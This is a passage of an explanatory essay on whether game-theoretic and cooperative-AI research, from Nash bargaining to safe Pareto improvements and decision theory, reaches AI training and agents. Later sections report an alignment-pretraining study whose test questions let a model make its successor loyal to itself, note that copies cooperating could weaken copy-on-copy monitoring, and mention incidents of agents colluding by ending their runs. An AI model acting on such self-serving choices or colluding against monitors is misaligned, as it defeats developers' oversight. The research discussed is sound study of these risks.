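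A version of their example has three equally large groups of people judging answers A, B and C. The first group always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. B then beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each in two thirds of comparisons, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replace the reward model with a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability P that a person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest possible rival π′:

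π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

In this two-player game, one side's gain is the other's loss. If both sides play π*, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and no rival can beat π* more than half the time.

Suppose the first group in the example shrinks to 30.3 per cent of the population and the other two grow to 34.8 per cent each. A reward model now scores A slightly higher than B or C, so a language model that maximizes the score always answers A. In the Nash equilibrium, the model answers A and B 34.8 per cent of the time each and C 30.3 per cent, so a small change in the population changes its behaviour only slightly instead of making it jump to one answer.

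To approximate the equilibrium, the trainer generates one answer from the current model and another from a blend of the current and original models. The preference model estimates the probability that the first answer is better, and that probability is the first answer's reward. Munos and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this procedure converges to the equilibrium of a game that also penalizes policies for differing from the original model.

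Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing text, with a larger language model as judge. The judge preferred the best version to an RLHF model in 59.8 per cent of comparisons. But the result depended heavily on the opponent used in training, and a version trained only against the original model won 14.8 per cent. They warn that the two approaches are hard to compare fairly because each relies on a different learned model of human preference, and they do not claim that theirs is superior.

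Better summaries are useful whether or not the model ever interacts with another agent, so any gain here is general. The researchers were partly motivated by alignment, since they wanted models to reflect the diversity of human preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, from the same year, with first posing the learning problem this way.

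### Step-by-step procedures for negotiators

A developer can also put game theory into an agent's instructions without any training. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents workflows, or fixed sequences of reasoning steps, for language models that play games and negotiate. When both sides move at once, the workflow has the model find its best reply to each of the opponent's moves and the opponent's best reply to each of its own. The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves that are best replies to each other.

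When the sides take turns, the model works backwards from the end. In one of the games, Alice can stay out of a conflict, which gives both sides 0, or escalate. If she escalates, Bob can back down, which gives her 1 and him −2, or escalate too. Alice can then back down, which gives her −2 and Bob 1, or fight on, which gives them −1 each. She would fight on, since −1 is better than −2. Bob can foresee this, so he would escalate and get −1 instead of −2. Alice should therefore stay out, since she would get −1 by escalating and gets 0 by staying out.

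Without the workflow, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each reached this solution in two of ten trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none, and o1, an early reasoning model, in all ten. Across ten games, the four models reached an equilibrium in 32 to 78 per cent of trials. Hua and colleagues report that the workflows markedly improved the models' choices, produced nearly optimal divisions in negotiations, and made them harder to exploit.

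Those gains are strategic, and they don't always favour cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs, both Sonnet models defected in all ten trials when they could not communicate. After four rounds of messages they never both defected, and GPT-4o and Opus changed in much the same way. Hua and colleagues count this as a loss of rationality, because the models trusted promises that nothing enforced. Two agents that follow the workflow would both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

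These models date from 2024, and o1's results suggest that such workflows may not have stayed useful for long. In the five turn-based games, o1 reached the equilibrium in 98 per cent of trials without help, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-4o. If general reasoning training soon supplies the same skill, the workflow only brings the gain slightly earlier.

### How long the borrowing took

The table lists these cases and how many years passed between each idea's publication and its use. "General" means performance on tasks that need no other agent, and "strategic" means performance in dealing with other agents.

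| Idea borrowed | Who used it | Years | What it improved, or was meant to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program equilibrium (2004) | Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) | 21 | Strategic; gain from reading code not measured |
| Cooperation between similar programs (2023) | Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) | 2 | Strategic |
| Program equilibrium (2004) | *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) | 21 | Teamwork with a shared goal |
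| Nash bargaining solution (1950) | Navon and colleagues (2022) | 72 | General; improved on most benchmarks |
| Kalai's unequal weights (1977) | *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) | 46 | General |
| Nash bargaining solution (1950) | *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) | 75 | General |
| Nash equilibrium (1950) | Munos and colleagues (2023) | 73 | General; superiority over RLHF not established |
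| Nash equilibrium (1950) | Hua and colleagues (2024) | 74 | Strategic; improved |

Some of these uses had precedents. Navon and colleagues cite 2006 work that applied Nash bargaining to reinforcement learning and a 2020 paper that used the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to balance several objectives in an optimization method.

The long delays mostly reflect how long AI took to reach a problem that fitted the idea. Nobody could have used Nash's solution to combine a deep network's gradients in 1950. Once somebody has translated an idea into machine learning terms, researchers can reuse it much sooner. For example, the paper on auxiliary learning appeared 11 months after Navon and colleagues' paper. A new theorem in bargaining theory could therefore spread faster than Nash's did, because researchers already know how to treat tasks as players.

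The 2025 cases are all research prototypes. They show that current researchers draw on this theory to train models and build agents, but none documents its use in a leading commercial model.

### Selected successes

These cases show that theory about agents can be put to use and can raise general performance, which refutes the claim that it never can. They can't support an estimate of how often this happens, because they are all successes. Game theorists have published a vast number of results since 1950, and we can infer little from a handful of applications about the chance that any particular theorem will find a use.

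A more serious problem for the argument is that most of the ideas come from classical game theory. Nash and Kalai were not trying to make AI safe, and Tennenholtz was thinking about software agents on the Internet. A capabilities externality is by definition an effect of safety-motivated research, so the gains that Navon and colleagues achieved are not one. Those gains are evidence only by analogy of what might happen with newer theory.

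The analogy is imperfect because the ideas that entered training are short and very general. "Maximize the product of the gains" applies to any conflict between objectives, and "find a policy that no rival beats" applies to any set of comparisons. By contrast, FairBot needs a counterpart whose policy it can prove things about, and a surrogate goal is useful only if someone makes threats. None of the systems in the table uses Löb's theorem, a safe Pareto improvement or a surrogate goal. The Kimi K2 agents could read their opponents' code and write elaborate conditional programs, yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on tit for tat.

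Someone might still find an unexpected use for the newer theory. For example, a trainer who teaches a model several tasks at once would like a guarantee that performance on none gets worse, which resembles the guarantee that a safe Pareto improvement gives to players. But the method of Navon and colleagues already picks a direction that reduces the error on every task, at least for small enough steps, so it's unclear what the trainer would gain from the newer theory.

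Age also explains part of the difference. Safe Pareto improvements are only a few years old, and most ideas in the table took longer than that to reach training, so it would be surprising if anyone had used them there yet. The similarity-based agent shows that the delay can be as short as two years when developers follow the theory closely. But its developers were studying cooperation, with funding from organisations concerned about safety. The idea stayed within the field, and they used the agent to test how cooperation emerges, so any gain in capabilities depends on whether other developers adopt the idea.

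## Doubts that the theory changes practice

If ideas such as the similarity-based agent stay within the field that produced them, the theory will do little for AI capabilities, but it will do little for safety either. There are two reasons to expect this: practitioners may seldom use game theory at all, and AI systems may be able to work out results about program equilibrium or surrogate goals unaided by the time anyone needs them. Economists have argued for decades about whether practitioners use game theory, and one famous case is part of that debate.

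### A game theorist's denial

Ariel Rubinstein, of Tel Aviv University and New York University, has spent much of his life on game theory, including models of bargaining. In *The best books on Game Theory*, Roell asked him whether the theory had ever pleasantly surprised him in practice. He said it never had and categorically couldn't. He told her he had never seen a game theorist use the theory to give better advice than a layman would.

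Rubinstein compares formal models to fables. A good fable can change how people see a situation, but it doesn't tell them what to do tomorrow. A model is precise because it leaves out most details, and those details matter a great deal in a real negotiation. He also thinks people confuse the theory with the theorists, some of whom are clever, practical people who would give good advice without the theory. In EconTalk's *Ariel Rubinstein on Game Theory and Behavioral Economics*, he adds that game theorists have a natural incentive to exaggerate how useful their subject is.

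In *Economic Fables*, Rubinstein discusses a game in which following the theory would cost a player money. An airline has lost two travellers' suitcases, which held identical souvenirs. Each traveller separately names a value between $180 and $300. The airline pays both the lower figure, but takes $5 from whoever named the higher one and gives $5 extra to whoever named the lower one. If both say $300, each gets $300, but either could get $304 by saying $299 instead. If each expects the other to say $299, then $298 is better. The same reasoning applies to every figure above $180, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to say $180.

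Rubinstein gave this game to more than 13,000 people, many of them game theory students or people at his lectures. Only 20 per cent chose the equilibrium, $180. Another 45 per cent chose $300, and 19 per cent chose something between $295 and $299. Against a random respondent, a player who chooses $180 gets about $184 on average, while one who chooses $298 or $299 gets about $262. Among the game theory students, 23 per cent chose the equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent of the others, so their courses may have led some of them to make a less profitable choice.

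These were answers to a hypothetical question, though Rubinstein thinks small payments would not have improved them. A bigger limitation is that the game tests equilibrium as advice to somebody who faces ordinary people, whereas much of the theory of cooperation between AI systems is meant for the designers of agents. A designer writes the rule that the agent follows, and she may also be able to change what the players can see or promise. If the two travellers submitted programs of Tennenholtz's kind, for example, both could claim $300 in equilibrium, because a traveller who switched programs would face an opponent that claims $180 and would get at most $180.

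Rubinstein also concedes that logic was useful in the development of computer science, though he says it does not make anyone a better judge. This concession matters more for software than for economic policy. He recalls complaints that computer scientists in Israel were too abstract, and he now gives their teaching in the 1970s and 1980s part of the credit for the country's high-tech industry. He describes this effect as indirect and cultural. Research on program equilibrium could influence the people who build agents in a similar way, but that influence would be almost impossible to trace.

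### What theory did for the spectrum auctions

The usual counterexample to Rubinstein's view is the US radio spectrum auctions, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began in 1994. In *Market Design*, John McMillan, a game theorist whom the FCC hired to advise its staff, counts these auctions and the deregulation of electricity markets as the two big policy applications of theory. Rubinstein told Roell that the press and some game theorists were wrong to present the 1994 auction as a triumph for the theory.

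Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, describes in detail what the theorists contributed. The FCC had given licences away, first through hearings and then by lottery. In 1993 Congress told it to design auctions that would allocate them efficiently. One of the main difficulties was that a licence can be worth more to a company that also holds another. Suppose a company values two licences at 100 million dollars each if it gets both, but values either one alone at only 50 million. If the FCC sells them one after the other, the company may pay 80 million for the first, lose the second, and end up with a licence worth 50 million to it. If it bids cautiously to avoid this, the licences may go to a company that values them less.

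Preston McAfee, who had described a cooperative program in the 1980s, proposed a solution on behalf of one telephone company. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson did the same for another. All the licences would be on sale at once, over many rounds, and bidding on every licence would stay open until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any. A company could then follow the price of the pair during the bidding. Milgrom and Wilson also proposed an activity rule. A bidder who did not keep bidding on enough licences would lose the right to bid on many later, so nobody could wait and learn from the others' bids. The FCC adopted both ideas. By 2002 it had run more than two dozen such auctions, which raised many billions of dollars.

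Some problems only became clear in practice. In early auctions, bidders used the last three digits of a six-digit bid to name a licence, which let them threaten rivals who were competing for it. In 1997 the FCC responded by allowing only preset bid increments. Other questions had no analytical solution, so researchers explored them with computer calculations and laboratory experiments. One was whether companies should be able to bid on packages of licences, which economists had discussed from the beginning. With n licences there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible packages, and finding the best combination of bids can be intractable in the worst case. Small regional bidders might also each wait for the others to raise their bids enough to beat a national company.

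In 1995 Roth began to redesign the clearinghouse that assigns American doctors to their first jobs, and he found that none of the theorems in his book on the subject applied directly. They were about simpler markets, without married couples who need two jobs in the same city. Only the counterexamples applied, and they showed that problems could occur but not how often. Calculations then showed that the worst problems were rare in large markets, and the simple theory was a surprisingly good guide. More than 20,000 doctors a year have since found positions through the new design.

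Roth agrees with Rubinstein that one can't derive a design directly from a theorem, but he thinks theory, experiments and computation together can produce one, much as engineers use simple physics to build bridges while also studying wind and soil. He considers the connection between theory and the final decisions somewhat looser for the spectrum auctions than for the doctors, and he quotes McAfee and McMillan's conclusion that the real value of the theory lay in developing intuition.

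Others think the participants claim too much. In *Designs on the Mechanism*, Nik-Khah (2005) found no consensus on what game theory contributed or even on how well the auctions performed. He later argued that the telephone companies directed the work of the economists they hired, and so influenced the auction format. *A tale of two auctions* (2008), which draws on the FCC's archives, likewise finds that commercial funding determined how much economists took part and in what way. Most accounts of the auctions come from people who were involved, and the article describes these accounts as boastful about the results and oddly reticent about how the economists achieved them.

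Guala, in *Getting the FCC auctions straight*, replies that Nik-Khah's account is largely right but incomplete. He agrees that game theory did not determine the auction design on its own. But he points to a conference in January 1994 where John Ledyard, an economist who had long favoured package bidding, publicly accepted that the rival design was easier to implement and likely to achieve the same aims. Ledyard cited experiments at his own university. Commercial interests alone do not easily explain this, or why economists returned to package bidding soon after the first auctions. Guala concludes that a different theory would have led to a different auction. He also says that proving the auctions efficient would be very hard, since nobody knows what the licences were worth to the bidders.

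Santos and Rodrigues (2009) examined the same dispute to test a bolder idea from sociology, that economists can make their theories true by building markets that fit them. They concluded that economics "in a very loose sense" had helped to build a market, which hardly anyone would deny, but that the spectrum auctions had not made auction theory true in any meaningful way.

On balance, this evidence counts against Rubinstein's claim that the theory is never useful. Theorists proposed the activity rule for a strategic reason, and the FCC used it. Rubinstein could reply that Milgrom and Wilson are clever and might have thought of it without the theory, but nobody can test that.

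Conditions were also favourable in this case. One agency had to produce an auction within about a year, it could impose the rules on every bidder, and the bidders could afford to hire theorists. The FCC also had its own experts. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* credits Milgrom, Wilson and others with a critical role, but adds that the agency needed senior economists on its staff to seek and interpret their advice. By contrast, no authority can yet require two rival companies to let their AI agents read each other's code or play token games, though a government or the owner of a large trading platform might one day do so. Without such a requirement, SPIs would have to spread through voluntary adoption, and the auctions provide no evidence that this works.

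### Doubts within AI research

AI researchers have also raised doubts. In *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007), Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager criticised how their field used the concept of equilibrium. Researchers often proposed a learning rule and then tried to prove that agents who all followed it would reach a Nash equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues questioned this goal. An engineer who builds a single agent wants it to earn as much as possible against the opponents it will probably meet, who may not be playing an equilibrium. For example, an agent that converged to $180 when learning to play the suitcase game against Rubinstein's respondents would have failed.

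This objection is weaker when one company trains all the agents, because it can then choose how they all behave. It is stronger for programs like FairBot. Against an opponent whose behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's code, FairBot never does better than a program that always defects. If the opponent always cooperates, FairBot gets 3 and the defector gets 5, and if the opponent always defects, both get 1. FairBot has an advantage only once other agents respond to what they read or prove about it. No company therefore has a reason to adopt it first, since it would gain nothing until others followed.

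Daniel Dewey raised doubts about research closer to this topic in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, which he published in 2017 while working for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, was then trying to develop a theory of how ideal agents should reason and make decisions. The work on FairBot by Barasz and colleagues grew out of the same interests. Dewey thought well of the researchers but considered it fairly unlikely that their theory would apply to the AI systems people would build. He also noted that the programme had few supporters among other AI researchers, and he thought research on training systems to reason as people do was more promising.

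Dewey was judging a whole research programme, and cooperation between programs was a small part of it. His main doubt still seems reasonable, since no one can use theorems about ideal reasoners to derive what a large neural network will do. Recent experiments in which language models write and read programs weaken that doubt only a little, because these experiments are research prototypes.

Citations also provide statistical evidence about how far theory usually is from use. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017), in *The dual frontier*, used them to connect 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research papers. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away from it, an older paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Of the papers that anyone had cited, 80 per cent were connected to some later patent, typically by two to four steps. Mathematics papers tended to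 be further away than papers in most other fields.

A sceptic can argue that the distance between papers and patents makes practical use less likely, since at every step somebody has to notice an idea and find a use for it. But the high share of connected papers supports the opposite view, that even remote work often proves useful. The data can't settle this because a citation does not show that an inventor needed the older paper. Patents are also a poor measure of uptake in AI, where a developer can use a method from a paper the same week without patenting anything. At most, the study suggests that the usual path from a theorem to a product is long, which fits the delays of several decades between Nash's results and their use in training.

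### Whether advanced AI would find the theory unaided

The second doubt is that even if the theory were useful, AI systems may work it out for themselves. Bargaining failures between AI systems are most dangerous when the systems are very capable, and very capable systems should be able to do game theory. The proof that two FairBots cooperate takes only three steps once one knows Löb's theorem, and a small group of people worked out safe Pareto improvements within a few years. Systems that stood to lose heavily from a conflict would also have a strong reason to look for such ideas. If they would find them in time, research today makes almost no difference, good or bad.

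Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* offers a reply, using the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded a nuclear war as a catastrophe, but they came close to one. According to the article, making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a better result, because two of the problems in such a crisis have little to do with bargaining skill.

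One problem is equilibrium selection. In the concert game, a cleverer player can list the equilibria faster, but she cannot tell from the list which one the other player will choose or which bargaining rule that player will insist on.

The other is the choice of a prior, the probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence about its counterpart. Suppose one system demands 10 from another and threatens to cause damage of 30 if it refuses. The second system should comply if it thinks the probability that the threat is real exceeds one third. If its prior is 20 per cent, it refuses. If the first system expected that prior to be 50 per cent and bound itself to carry out the threat, it then causes the damage, even though neither system has made a mistake in reasoning. Evidence from earlier encounters might bring their beliefs together, but agents can interpret the same behaviour in different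 ways. In machine learning, priors may depend on accidents of training, such as which opponents an agent practised against.

Two capable systems that tried to agree on a rule first would have to bargain over it, because every rule favours one of them, and they might then have to bargain over how to settle that dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk grants that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to reach a mutually acceptable rule through discussion, but it sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

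As indirect evidence, the article cites experiments with people in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western students were usually 42 to 48 per cent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. People with different upbringings may thus learn different ideas of an acceptable deal, much as separately trained agents did in the experiments by Stastny and colleagues. Most studies also find that people cooperate less with members of other cultures than with members of their own, but the article treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers would also explain it.

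The article proposes that today's developers should coordinate because they know less than their successors will. Suppose one rule will eventually give company A 60 and company B 40, and another rule will give the reverse. If both companies know this, each insists on the rule that favours it. If neither can tell which rule will favour it, each expects 50 from either rule, and they can adopt whichever comes up first. Even so, in the article's simple model, agreement is assured when one developer clearly moves first and the other adapts, but not when both choose at about the same time, as they might in a close race.

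This reply succeeds against the claim that competence is enough, but it is less clear that it supports more theoretical research. On this account, developers need an agreement, and they could make one with bargaining rules that have been in textbooks for decades. The reply also applies poorly to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are attractive because the players don't have to agree on a fair division first. Systems that can't settle on one rule would have good reason to discover SPIs, and the argument about equilibria and priors doesn't show that they would fail to do so.

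### Commitments that come too early

The Center on Long-Term Risk raises this objection in its research agenda on SPIs and largely accepts it. It agrees that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will likely use SPIs by default. It still supports further work because it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, and because the conflicts in question could be so bad that making SPI use even modestly more likely would be worthwhile. It also thinks general progress in AI may not carry over to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. In its experience, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of context, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

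The main worry is lock-out, where a person or an AI system makes a decision that rules out SPIs before anyone has thought about them. Even a system that later understands the theory perfectly may then be unable to use it. This answers the second doubt better than the argument about equilibria does, because it depends on when decisions are made and not on what advanced systems can figure out.

The agenda gives an example in which the mistake looks like good safety practice. A developer worries that its AI system will drift from its intended values, so it forbids the system to change them without human approval. Later, a conflict between AI systems kills everyone who could give approval. The system then can't adopt a surrogate goal, even if it is certain its owners would have wanted one. The developer could have avoided this by allowing the system to adopt surrogate goals when it has no way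 to ask.

Lock-out can also happen through incentives, because a surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. If the agent sets its demands first, it does so with nothing at stake in the surrogate goal. Counterparts may then suspect that it demanded more because it expected any damage to fall on the surrogate goal, and they could refuse to take part. Developers who let their systems fix demands early might therefore remove the incentive to use SPIs, even without forbidding them.

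Capable systems won't necessarily keep their commitments flexible, for instance by each promising to drop its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. A system that will back down when it meets a high demand gives its opponent a reason to make one. Each may therefore prefer a commitment it can't revoke, and two systems that reason this way can end up demanding more in total than there is to share.

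The Center proposes to prevent lock-out by testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, writing a checklist of risk factors, and explaining the problem to technical staff at AI companies. It also mentions putting good material about SPIs into training data. These steps require far less of a developer than building agents that prove theorems about each other, and a clause in a policy adds practically nothing to what a model can do. If the theory influences practice in this way, it could matter for safety while barely advancing capabilities.

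The plan may still fail. The Center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well results from today's models will apply to future ones. A checklist would help little if the danger comes mostly from a race to commit first. Interventions could even backfire, for example by making systems delay commitments that would have supported an SPI. The agenda also relies on scenarios. Nobody has yet seen a real system lose a valuable SPI in this way, so any estimate of the probability of lock-out is a matter of judgement.

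### What low influence would imply

A simple model shows how the two doubts affect the value of a piece of research. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let u be the probability that someone uses the result, and c the share of this use that would have happened anyway. Let B be the benefit if the result is used, H the harm, and K the cost of the research, all in the same units. Then

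value = u(1 − c)(B − H) − K.

The first doubt says that u is small, and the second says that c is close to 1. With B = 100, H = 20 and K = 1, the model gives these values:

| Probability of use (u) | Share that would happen anyway (c) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.84 |

In the second row, the expected harm is only 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2. But the expected benefit is 1, which equals the cost, so even this small harm makes the total negative. The research breaks even at u = 0.025. Anyone who defends the theory by saying that hardly anybody will use it is therefore also giving a reason not to fund it. The third row shows that the second doubt can lead to the same result. Even with a 10 per cent chance of use, the research isn't worth its cost if advanced AI would supply nine tenths of that use anyway.

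The Center on Long-Term Risk would object to the value of B. If preventing a conflict is worth ten times as much, and the harm is also ten times as large, the research breaks even at u = 0.0025, so a 2 per cent chance of use is more than enough. The sceptic then has to argue that the true probability is below 0.25 per cent, and neither side has data that could distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance.

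The model also assumes that good and bad uses are equally likely. If they have separate probabilities, u_B and u_H, the value becomes

(1 − c)(u_B × B − u_H × H) − K.

With these numbers, if harmful use is more than five times as likely as beneficial use, the research does more harm than good even before subtracting its cost. For example, if u_B is 0.02 and u_H is 0.15, the value is 0.5 × (2 − 3) − 1 = −1.5.

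Such a gap could arise because cooperation often takes two parties, while one party can make a threat alone. For example, two companies might each adopt a method for making commitments, independently, with probability p. The method brings a benefit of 100 only if both adopt it, since each can then make its cooperation conditional on the other's. It brings a harm of 20 if at least one adopts it, because a company can use it to make demands. At p = 0.1, both adopt it with probability 0.01 and at least one does with probability 0.19. With c = 0.5 and K = 1, the value of the research is 0.5 × (1 − 3.8) − 1 = −2.4. At p = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and the value is 0.5 × (25 − 15) − 1 = 4. The value is positive when p is above about 0.38.

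In this version, a method that few companies adopt does more harm than one that none adopt, and it becomes valuable only when it is widely used. The result depends on one-sided use being harmful, which is plausible for a general method of making binding commitments. It is less plausible for a surrogate goal, because a single company can adopt one to protect itself without leaving the party making the threats worse off.

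## Whether AI systems shorten the path from paper to agent

In the cases described so far, an engineer had to read about an idea and decide to build it. AI systems could remove that step. A model might learn the theory from its training text, or an AI system might do the research itself and turn the result into code.

### Theory as training text

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI companies add high-quality resources about SPIs to their training data, which it considers one of the very simple things they could do. An experiment on other kinds of behaviour gives some reason to think this would work.

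Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the text about AI. They then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question offered two actions, one of which would serve an AI system's own goals against its developers' wishes. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model itself.

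For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, in which an AI system faces a similar situation and chooses well or badly. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, and they made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, in per cent.

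| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus examples of bad choices | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus examples of good choices | 9 | 6 |

Much of the effect of the good examples survived after all the models went through the same further training on conversations and human preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples then chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points. A company could therefore try something similar with SPIs without much extra training or loss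 of capability.

But a paper about SPIs has little in common with these documents, which showed AI systems making almost exactly the choices that the questions were about. Fifty papers of 20,000 tokens each would also come to only a million tokens, while the synthetic documents in each training run came to about 5.5 billion. A company that wanted a similar effect would probably have to generate a great many stories and reports in which AI systems adopt surrogate goals. The experiment also shows only that text can change which of two options a model picks, whereas an agent in a real negotiation would have to notice that an SPI was possible and work out the details.

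Models could also learn the wrong lesson from text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that models learn from their initial training text how an "AI assistant" behaves, and that later training may leave in place whatever fits that picture. Papers on bargaining describe some AI systems that adopt SPIs and others that rush to lock in incompatible demands, and it is hard to predict which behavior a model would take as normal. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model that had read examples of bad choices behaved better than the ordinary model after both had gone through the later training.

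### What models know about decision theory

Researchers already test models on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, so existing tests can show whether models absorb theory of this general kind. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. These problems matter for AI systems because a company can run many copies of one model.

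In the original problem, box A holds $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the player to take only box B, and otherwise left it empty. The player can take box B or both boxes. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action that causes the best result. Because the money is already in place, CDT recommends taking both boxes, which yields $1,000 more than taking only box B. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that is the best evidence of a high payoff. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking only box B has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected payoff of $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only box B when p exceeds 0.5005.

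The same disagreement arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Suppose the copy makes the same choice as the player with probability q. With the usual payoffs, a player who cooperates can expect 3q, and one who defects can expect q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. EDT recommends cooperating if q is above 5/7, while CDT recommends defecting whatever q is. Two copies that follow EDT can therefore cooperate without reading each other's code or making any commitment.

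According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version of the question set, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box or two. Guessing would get 40 per cent of the first group right. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces part of one question, in which Alice is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and wonders whether to wear a sleep mask. If she follows EDT, the mask helps her, because she would take both boxes once she saw the million dollars, and a predictor who foresaw this would leave box B empty. Wearing the mask, she would take only box B, and the predictor would fill it.

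Such questions are now easy for models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, answered 98 per cent of the 407 questions correctly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, also covers attitudes towards decision theories. Models that understood the theories better agreed more often with EDT, as Oesterheld and colleagues had found in 2024. Both understanding and agreement with EDT rose when a model spent more computation on an answer. But these models may not favour EDT. In most of its answers at the highest effort setting, Mythos 5 mentioned functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure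 does everywhere, including in a predictor's model of the agent.

Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a close relative recommends. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT's recommendation matched EDT's, and it always followed that recommendation. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT's recommendation matched CDT's and not EDT's, and it followed FDT in 10.

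One of these answers was about a blackmail problem from the 2017 paper. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. A scandal costs the agent $150 million. An agent using EDT pays, because payment is evidence that there is no scandal. An agent using FDT compares whole policies. Suppose a scandal happens one time in a hundred. An agent that always refuses loses 0.01 × 150 = $1.5 million on average. An agent that always pays loses the same amount to scandals and also pays $100 million in the other 99 cases, for an average total of $100.5 million. Mythos 5 recognised the problem, named the paper and refused to pay.

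This is good evidence that conceptual research can reach a leading commercial model through text. Yudkowsky and Soares trained no system, and nine years later a model applied their theory to choose between actions. Anthropic doesn't say how much text about FDT the model was trained on, or whether anyone selected that text for training. The answer ends with a guess about the expected reply, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected the answer. A model that recommends refusing to pay in a test might therefore still pay in a real negotiation.

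Anthropic expects models that lean towards evidential decision theory to be better at cooperating with their own copies, even without direct contact. This might make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them, but harder for developers to use one copy to monitor another. Agents may already collude without a designer's help. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which some AI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, though nothing in this account shows that decision theory was the cause.

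Later training may also weaken what a model learned from text. Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning favours causal decision theory (CDT), because many of its algorithms reward actions for the payoffs they cause.

Researchers wrote DTBench's questions to measure reasoning, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also uses them to measure how similar two agents are. The measure is the share of questions that both agents answer the same way (about 34 per cent for two random policies). This helps researchers study whether agents cooperate with counterparts that resemble them.

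### Arguments that have no answer key

A score of 98 per cent on DTBench seems to conflict with the Center on Long-Term Risk's experience that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. The likely explanation is that DTBench questions have correct answers, while much SPI research consists of conceptual questions with no known answer to check against. For example, nobody can look up whether a counterpart should insist on participation independence or on the stronger foreknowledge independence.

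*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of answers by testing whether models can judge arguments. In an early version of the dataset, experts rated 951 critiques of short texts for strength, correctness, clarity and other qualities, and the researchers compared models' ratings with the experts'.

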